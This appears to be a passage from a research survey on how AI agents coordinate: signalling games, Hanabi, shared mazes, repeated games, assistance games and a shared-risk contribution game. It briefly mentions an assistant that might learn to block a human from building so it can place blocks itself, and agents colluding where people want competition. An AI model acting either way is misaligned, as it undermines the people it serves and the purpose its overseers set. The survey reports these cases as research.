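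Hayler and colleagues then told the models that their partner was an identical copy. If a model always defaults to the same code, it should then be able to signal safely and earn 10. But GPT-5.2 removed the wall only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned the light on for both animals, so Bob learned nothing from the light.

The researchers also asked models to write programs that play both roles, Alice and Bob. Pairing Alice from one program with Bob from another gave these average scores.

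| Model that wrote the program | Both roles from one program | Separate programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | −3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 | −1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 | 1.2 |

The middle column uses only three pairings per model, so its values are rough. Still, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were consistent from one program to the next, and both did badly with the other models' programs. GPT-5.2 could evidently keep to one code when it wrote both roles together. It may have failed as a live player because it had to choose Alice's move without working out Bob's reply in the same detail.

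### Why knowing about the copy could help in one study and hurt in the other

Two copies can succeed in a matching game through a shared habit of always choosing the same action. In the cat-and-dog game, Alice sends no message if she always does the same thing. She needs a different action for each animal, and Bob needs to interpret both correctly.

The games also differ in how much their payoffs help players coordinate. Sinishaw and colleagues used uneven payoffs to avoid accidental ties, so many of their games should have one best outcome. Copies of a model can find it without a convention by reading the payoff table in the same way. In the cat-and-dog game, the two codes have equal payoffs.

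The standards of success also differ, so a moderately reliable habit could beat random guessing and still lose to the safe option. Signalling is the better choice only if Bob guesses correctly more than 75% of the time. If he is right 70% of the time, he earns 4 on average, which is more than the 0 he would earn by guessing at random but less than the 5 guaranteed by the safe option.

Only Hayler and colleagues compared the same models with and without the sentence about identical copies. Sinishaw and colleagues describe no such comparison, so their scores show that some copies coordinate well, but not that knowing they were playing with copies helped them. No model appears in both studies, so differences between the models could also explain the results. Running the same models in both sets of games, with and without that sentence, would distinguish between these possibilities.

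### When names help and when they mislead

Shared training text gives language models an advantage when a game's labels suggest only one answer. In a small card game that Hayler and colleagues tested, the first player can choose action A or C to signal whether the card is 1 or 2, or choose B for a safe 8 points. In the version where either way of matching A and C to the cards can earn 10 points, programs written by different models averaged 9.5 when paired. They matched A with 1 and C with 2, following alphabetical and numerical order. Methods that ignore labels, such as Other-Play, would lead the first player to choose B and get 8.

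In the original version of the game, only the reverse code always earns 10. Programs by different models averaged 6.5 because some followed the rewards and others followed the alphabet. A similar conflict arose when one lever had a slightly higher reward than the rest and another had a big red arrow. Either choice would work if both players made it, but Gemini 3 Pro consistently chose the higher reward, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs.

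Labels can also change with the language. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German. Two agents that both use alphabetical order could therefore reach opposite codes if they read the same website in different languages.

Hayler and colleagues tried to prevent such clashes by adding a short statement of principles to every agent's prompt, instructing agents to avoid any signal or division of roles that they could swap for an equivalent one. Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 then earned 5 in every cat-and-dog game, in all 16 pairings. Without the principles, the pairings had averaged between −1 and 7. Showing the models examples of good coordination in other games was less reliable, and some pairings still averaged −1.

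The principles work only if both developers adopt them, much as Other-Play works best when both designers use it. They can also make agents too cautious. In a ten-round version of the cat-and-dog game, where players could establish a code during play, copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96 points out of 100 without the principles, and copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 83. With the principles, both took the safe option in every round and earned 50. In another game, two players had to cross a fragile bridge one at a time. The principles discouraged them from assigning an arbitrary leader, and copies of Grok 4.1 Fast failed 30% of the time instead of 14%.

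### Hanabi without elaborate codes

Hanabi adds dozens of turns and much more to remember. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including o3, Grok-3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all from 2025. Each model played only with copies of itself, in ten games at each team size from two to five.

One prompt gave only the basic state of the game. Another also listed what each card could still be, offered strategy advice and asked the model to work out probabilities. The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points out of 25. Models trained to reason at length generally scored above 13, and the others below 10. Ramesh and colleagues estimate that experienced human players score about 18 to 23. The researchers let teams keep their points after losing all three lives, so the models' scores would be lower under the published rules.

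In a third version, models received no list of possible cards and had to keep their own notes from turn to turn. Compared with the fuller prompt, o3 scored about 1.2 points lower, Grok-3-mini 2.1 lower, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each about 3.7 lower. The models' low scores may be due more to losing track of the game than to lacking conventions. The level-1 off-belief agents, which used no conventions, averaged almost 21 in two-player games under stricter scoring.

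Ramesh and colleagues tested one combination of different models, using the version with notes. Teams of Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok-3-mini and one to four copies of o4-mini scored in between. Even when Grok-3-mini took only a fifth of the turns, it added about 1.7 points. By contrast, the scores of Hu and colleagues' self-play agents collapsed when the agents changed partners.

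The researchers call this result preliminary because it comes from a single pair of models. The models may also have had little to lose with an unfamiliar partner, since a team that relies mainly on the literal content of hints has few private codes for a newcomer to misunderstand.

Hayler and colleagues did find clashing conventions in a smaller Hanabi with three colours, three ranks and one life. Most failures arose because the players made different assumptions about hints. For example, one player took a hint as an instruction to play every card it pointed to, while its partner had meant something else. With only one life, this misunderstanding ends the game with a score of 0. In the full game, a team could make the same mistake, lose one of three lives and carry on, and Ramesh and colleagues' scoring would not reflect much of the damage.

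Ramesh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, on Hanabi moves that another language model had rated. Its Hanabi score with the fuller prompt rose by 156%, to within about 3 points of o4-mini. Its win rate also rose, from about 61% to 72%, in a different cooperative game in which ten agents each name a number and the total must equal a hidden target.

### Two halves of a maze

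Partners who can talk have a chance to settle their conventions first. Davidson and colleagues tested how well 32 models, mostly from 2025, used that chance. Each model solved 6 × 6 mazes in three ways:

- alone, with the whole map
- alone, with two maps that each hid about half of the cells
- with a copy of itself, each holding one of the two maps

In the joint version, the copies could write whatever they liked but had to agree on every move. The score is (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance still to go. A pair that stopped two steps short in an eight-step maze would score 0.75.

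Half the models solved the mazes almost perfectly when given the whole map. About a third did worse with two partial maps, and nearly all did worse with a copy of themselves than alone. The version with two partial maps and the version with a copy contain the same information, so the difference between them measures how much performance drops when models have to exchange that information and agree. The drop was especially large for small models trained to imitate larger ones, such as gpt-5-nano.

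Partners can fail by reading coordinates in opposite orders, as the two copies of grok-3 did. Pairs that did more to establish common terms early, such as agreeing on the start and the goal, tended to do better, so the first message was important. Together, o3 and gpt-4.1-mini averaged 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when gpt-4.1-mini did. In Davidson and colleagues' examples, o3's opening message defined a coordinate system, gave its starting position and asked for the missing cells, while gpt-4.1-mini's only explained the map's symbols. When o3 spoke second, it partly copied its partner's looser style and planned one step at a time.

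The researchers then let o3 write only the opening message before a weaker model took over. This substantially improved the result, even though o3 had seen only half the map and could not have known the full route. The longer two weak models had been talking before o3 joined, the less it helped.

Two copies of the same model had about 40% lower odds of disagreeing than pairs of different models, but their disagreements were just as likely to be about strategy or terms. Disagreement could also be useful. In one game, gemini-2.5-flash wrongly rejected a move. A more agreeable partner might have followed the wrong map, but grok-3-mini kept its position, compared their maps again and got gemini-2.5-flash to correct the mistake.

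### Learning over repeated rounds

Partners who can't talk can still learn from earlier rounds. Several studies use the Battle of the Sexes, a variant of the dinner game in which both players want to meet but prefer different restaurants. In *Position* (2024), each player earns 10 for meeting at their own favourite, 7 for meeting at the other's, and nothing if they miss each other.

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) paired GPT-4 with a simple partner that alternated between the two options. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite. With the payoffs above, that earns 5 per round on average, whereas alternating with the partner would earn 8.5. When asked to predict the partner's next move before choosing its own, GPT-4 began to alternate too.

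Szlatincsán and colleagues tested language models on household chores and found that prediction did not help them; most of the predictions were wrong. But an alternating partner is easy to predict after a few rounds, so a model that uses its prediction has a clear advantage. *Position* therefore scores predicting a partner and responding well to it as separate abilities. Goel and colleagues measured the same distinction in Overcooked as the belief-action gap.

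Models differed widely in how well they used earlier rounds. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), copies of Claude 3.5 were coordinating almost perfectly by the end of a repeated Battle of the Sexes. GPT-4o reached moderate coordination, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated.

A broader comparison of newer models, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), found smaller differences in coordination. It tested 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 38 games with neutral, randomly assigned labels, and their coordination rates ranged from 0.62 to 0.85. In games like the prisoner's dilemma, where a player can gain by not cooperating, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's willingness to cooperate in such games is therefore a poor predictor of its ability to coordinate.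 The coordination rates come from games of several rounds in which models saw the full history, so they do not measure how often two strangers would match on the first move.

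## What do these games show about building cooperative AI?

An agent can be willing to cooperate and still fail to coordinate. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish three ways in which groups of AI agents can fail:

- Miscoordination: agents with the same goal fail to achieve it.
- Conflict: agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have helped some of them and harmed none.
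- Collusion: agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as sellers in a market might.

Overcooked and Hanabi give all players the same payoff, so they can produce miscoordination but not conflict, while Diplomacy can produce both. Sharing a goal means more than wanting the same thing, since two runners who both want the only gold medal are rivals. People rarely share a goal exactly. Two football teammates both want to win, but each may also want to score. A company, however, can deploy several AI agents with exactly the same goal. Common-payoff games may therefore describe teams of machines better than teams of people.

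AI systems that share a goal can still fail to coordinate if they follow different conventions. Hammond and colleagues tested this by having pairs of GPT-3.5 models make way for emergency vehicles. They trained one model to pull over to the right, as American drivers do, and the other to pull over to the left, following Indian conventions. The trained pairs failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for pairs without this training. Because the researchers deliberately trained the models to follow opposing conventions, the results show how much such a mismatch can hurt coordination, but not how often it would occur among real vehicles.

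Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about each other, whereas conflict and collusion could get worse. If agents want the same outcome, one can announce its plan and the rest can follow, because nobody has a reason to lie. Miscoordination can still happen when there is no time to talk, or when the agents understand the same words differently, as with the two copies of grok-3 that could message each other freely but read coordinates in opposite orders.

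### Four abilities

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) groups the abilities cooperation requires into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and illustrates each with a small game.

To cooperate, an agent may need to understand what its partner will do. For example, Alice and Bob are each choosing which of two research problems to work on. Alice is happy with either as long as Bob joins her, but Bob will choose the first whatever she does. If she doesn't know this, she may choose the second and work alone.

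Communication helps in the Stag Hunt. Two hunters earn 1 each if both hunt the stag, a hunter who tries it alone loses 1.2, and anyone who hunts hares gets 0. Hunting the stag is worthwhile only if the other hunter is more than about 55% likely to do the same. Saying "stag" can lead both to hunt it, because a hunter who believes the message will want to join in, and the speaker will then want to follow through.

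In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Talking may achieve nothing, because each can pretend not to hear. But if one driver can visibly commit to going straight, the other's best response is to swerve. Institutions such as norms, contracts and laws can change the rewards themselves, which can make cooperation stable even in games like the prisoner's dilemma.

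Common-payoff games mostly test understanding and communication, along with conventions, which Dafoe and colleagues count as institutions. Hanabi players cannot gain by breaking a promise, so a high score is no evidence that an agent would keep a promise when breaking it would benefit the agent.

Dafoe and colleagues also distinguish "horizontal" coordination, between people or organisations with their own goals, from "vertical" coordination, between a person and a machine that acts for them. If the machine's goals exactly match the person's, the vertical case is a game of pure common interest, but the machine may lack information about what those goals are.

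### A reward that only one player knows

In an assistance game, a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed this game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as a formal definition of the problem of aligning a machine's values with a person's. The reward is R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H and a_R are the human's and robot's actions, and θ represents the human's preferences. The robot starts with a belief about θ and updates it by watching the human.

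In one of their examples, the human first makes two office supplies, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ = 0.52, someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that assumed people always act this way would conclude that θ is above ½ and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.04 to gain 3.2, so the shared reward gives people a reason to teach the robot.

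Teaching works only if both players interpret the lesson the same way. Suppose θ = 0.8 and the pair uses a reversed code, in which making two staples means "make paperclips". They earn 72.4 in total, almost as much as the 73.6 they would earn with the obvious code. But if the human uses the obvious code and the robot uses the reversed one, they earn 19.6. Few people would think of reversing the code here, but in the game with the cat, the dog and the light, neither code was more obvious.

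Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their optimal pair of policies is the best the players can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ. The researchers leave the choice among equally good pairs to future work.

An assistance game therefore contains a coordination problem as well as a preference-learning problem. Research on assistance games has usually avoided the coordination problem, for example by having the machine watch demonstrations and then act alone. The Overcooked experiments avoid preference learning, since the agents know that every soup earns 20 points, but some of them still wait at the wrong pot. Likewise, a household robot that knew exactly what its owner wanted for dinner could still block the owner's way to the stove.

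*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) separates the difficulty of coordinating from the difficulty of computing a good plan. In each round of its game, the human sees the current preference and acts, and the assistant responds after seeing only the action. With ten possible preferences and five actions per player, there are 5¹⁰ × 5⁵, or about 30 billion, pairs of policies. The paper's efficient algorithms guarantee a long-run average reward of at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of what the best fixed pair would get. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every such game unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This limit would apply even if a single controller chose both policies, so it comes from the difficulty of computing a plan rather than of coordinating.

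Coordination affects how quickly the players reach that level. Under the proved bounds, halving the average shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds when the players learn separately, but about four times as many when they start with a shared code that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies. These guarantees don't contradict the impossibility theorem for adaptive partners, because they assume that both players run algorithms designed for the purpose, which real people don't do.

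### Is the person teaching or just working?

A robot that learns from people also has to infer whether they are trying to teach it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that watches a person walk in order to learn whether it may cross the grass. If crossing is allowed, a person who is just walking crosses the grass or keeps to the pavement equally often, while a teacher always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of ½ that crossing is allowed. After seeing the person keep to the pavement, it should lower that probability to ⅓ if the person is just walking, and to 0 if the person is teaching.

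Milli and Dragan proved that mistaking an ordinary walker for a teacher is never better than the opposite mistake. Let H₀ be a person who acts literally and R₀ the robot's best response to that person. Let H₁ be a person who teaches R₀, and R₁ the best response to H₁. If U is the shared reward, then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first and last steps hold because no robot does better with a given kind of person than the one designed as the best response to that person. The middle step holds because someone who teaches R₀ does at least as well with it as someone who doesn't.

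They also tested both kinds of robot on routes that 60 people had taken through small grid worlds. The literal robot inferred the rewards slightly more accurately even from people who were trying to teach, although the difference was not statistically significant. Real teachers differed from the model of a teacher. A model that predicted people's actions better did not necessarily help the robot infer what they wanted.

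### Building a house from an unseen plan

Early experiments with assistance games used small grids and fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much larger game in Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. The assistant helps a human build a house from a plan that only the human can see. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, and each player has over 20,000 possible actions, many of them invalid at any moment. Each time either player places or removes a block, they earn 1 point if the action is correct and lose 1 if it is incorrect.

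The researchers first trained the assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. The assistant didn't know the plan and often guessed wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped a little, but the researchers warn that this could teach an assistant to keep the human from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. One part of a neural network estimates which block belongs at each location, and another predicts the human's next action. A search uses both estimates to compare possible moves. The table gives the assistants' average results when paired with a program that imitates human builders, on houses they had never seen.

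| Assistant | House completed | Building actions by the simulated human | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 games by five people and compared eight models of human players to find out which makes the best partner for training an AI assistant. After five minutes, people working alone had built 42% of a house. Models trained only to maximize reward had built 96–97%, and models trained only to imitate people had built 13–18%. Models that planned ahead but stayed close to the imitated play had built 40–44%. Assistants trained with these last models performed best, and those trained with the reward-maximizing models performed worst.

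Sixteen people then built the same house with different assistants. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate the expert. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that it learned from corrections, removing the remaining wrong blocks after someone removed one or two. However, the imitating assistant was a weak baseline because it had only nine recorded games of expert help to learn from.

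The experiment is a harder test of preference learning than of coordination. Both players can build anywhere, and a correct block earns the same reward no matter who places it, so the players seldom need to choose matching actions. They can also remove a wrong block, whereas a wrong hint in Hanabi may end the game.

*AssistanceZero* infers the plan, but an assistant could also try to help without knowing the goal. The agent in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) acts to increase how much a person's actions affect what happens next, and the method also works in Overcooked.

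### Learn about people first, or adapt to whoever appears?

AssistanceZero's final assistant trained with a model of human builders before working with any participants. An agent could instead start without assumptions about people and adapt to whatever partner it has.

A mathematical argument suggests that an agent could learn to predict a partner without any recordings of people. Suppose the partner follows one of 1,024 fixed rules, and the agent predicts each move by a majority vote among the rules that fit the partner's moves so far. Every wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so the agent can make at most ten mistakes. A powerful enough agent could treat every possible program as a candidate rule and give simpler programs more weight. It would make only a limited number of mistakes beyond those of the best program.

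But no practical system can consider every program, and the number of mistakes can be limited but still large. If the partner's rule starts with a weight of one in 2¹⁰⁰, the agent could make 100 mistakes. Even one mistake can permanently end cooperation if the partner never forgives.

Knowing something about people shortens the list of rules a partner might be following. If people follow only 16 of the 1,024 rules, the agent makes at most four mistakes. This knowledge also helps on the first move, before the agent has seen its partner act. Suppose two players must say the same word, either "heads" or "tails", and 80% of people say "heads". An agent that expects a person says "heads" and matches 80% of the time. An agent that must be equally ready for every conceivable partner has no reason to prefer either word and matches half the time. An agent that must work with a wider range of partners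 can coordinate less well with each of them.

Another objection to pure adaptation is that the agent may never learn what a person is. It needs only patterns that predict what happens around it, so it might treat a driver and a car as a single creature that moves at 150 km/h. That could be good enough for crossing the road but a poor basis for working out what the driver wants. A model trained on human behaviour in many settings has to capture what people have in common across those settings, and its designers know which part of the system represents people. However, people are a natural category, so a system able to adapt to almost anything would probably form the concept by itself.

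The experiments do not settle this disagreement. Human recordings clearly helped in Minecraft, but Fictitious Co-Play did well with people in Overcooked without using any. Milli and Dragan's result is a reason for caution about prior models, because a sophisticated but wrong assumption about people can be worse than a simple one.

### Partners who share only some goals

Real agents often have to decide whether to cooperate at all, a decision that common-payoff games leave out. An assistant may serve several people who want different things, and *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) points out that these people may act strategically when they show it their preferences. In a workplace, a worker may put their own tasks ahead of the project. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) allows for this in its model of an AI manager.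 In its tests on 20 simulated projects, managers based on GPT-5, by now an old model, struggled to reach the goal, respect the constraints and finish quickly all at once.

Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, studied the decision directly. A goal is worth pursuing if the agent wants it and can also achieve it, either alone or with someone else who wants it:

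G* = G_own ∩ (G_others ∪ G_solo)

In the first game, two players move around a grid. Reaching a corner gives a reward only if both go there, and each player values some corners at 1 and others at 0. A player who goes to the centre alone gets 0.2. Players can't leave a goal after reaching it, so heading for a valued corner makes sense only if the other player is more than 20% likely to come too. In the second game, players collect apples, oranges and plums, and some fruit takes two players to pick.

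Their method, GRILL, first learns from recorded play how to pursue each goal, then uses reinforcement learning to decide which goal to pursue. It earned more overall than three other methods did. When the two players had no goals in common, an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning chose the right square in the first game less than 30% of the time, usually going to a corner where nobody would join it. In the fruit game, over 90% of the goals GRILL pursued were worthwhile. But when the players shared goals, it missed chances to cooperate slightly more often than the other methods did.

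Predicting the other player's actions helped most when the agent had little or no information about that player's goals. Adding a prediction task to GRILL raised its average reward in the fruit game by 5.5% when the agent received a fairly clear cue about those goals, by 95.2% when the cue was very noisy, and by 142.6% when there was no cue. These results come from games with one simulated partner and a fully visible grid.

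### Paying a fair share whatever the risk

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in a game where a group has a common interest but each member would like the others to contribute. Six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p.

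A player who pays an equal share of the target keeps 20 of their 40 units. If nobody pays, each player keeps 40(1 − p) on average. So the group should pay nothing when p is below ½ and exactly 120 units when p is above ½. If there is no risk (p = 0), any payment is wasted.

The table shows results for groups made up of copies of one model. In the third column, the instructions use neutral wording and state that only the player's own payoff matters.

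| Model | Average paid at zero risk | Zero risk, own payoff stressed | Games reaching 120, all risk levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 100% |

All the models except Grok paid about 20 units at every positive level of risk. Strong risk aversion could explain paying that much when the risk is low, but not when it is zero. Three of the models usually answered correctly when asked which strategy would earn more at a given risk, but they still paid about the same.

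The researchers also placed each model with five scripted players who always paid 0 or always paid 4. The model's payments could not affect the outcome in either case, yet no model consistently paid nothing. Some early payments might have been meant to find out what the others would do. That cannot explain why Qwen and Grok kept paying after the outcome was certain, but they may have miscalculated the pool, since the prompt did not show the total.

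Groups made up of a single model could look reliable but fail when a different model replaced one player. Groups of six Gemini players always reached the target. When Qwen replaced one of them, only 11 of 30 groups did, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round and the others had not contributed enough extra to cover the gap. Groups of Claude or Grok players, which contributed more than they needed to, could absorb the shortfall. The study covers five models and one type of game, played ten times per condition, so it is better evidence that self-play can hide such weaknesses than that language models in general have them.

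The player who contributes least in a group ends up with the most, unless everyone loses everything. Huynh and colleagues simulated a population of six players who tended to copy higher earners, and the population came to favour Qwen. At a risk of 0.9, groups selected this way would reach the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for models chosen at random. Common-payoff games don't have this selection pressure, because every player in a group earns the same.
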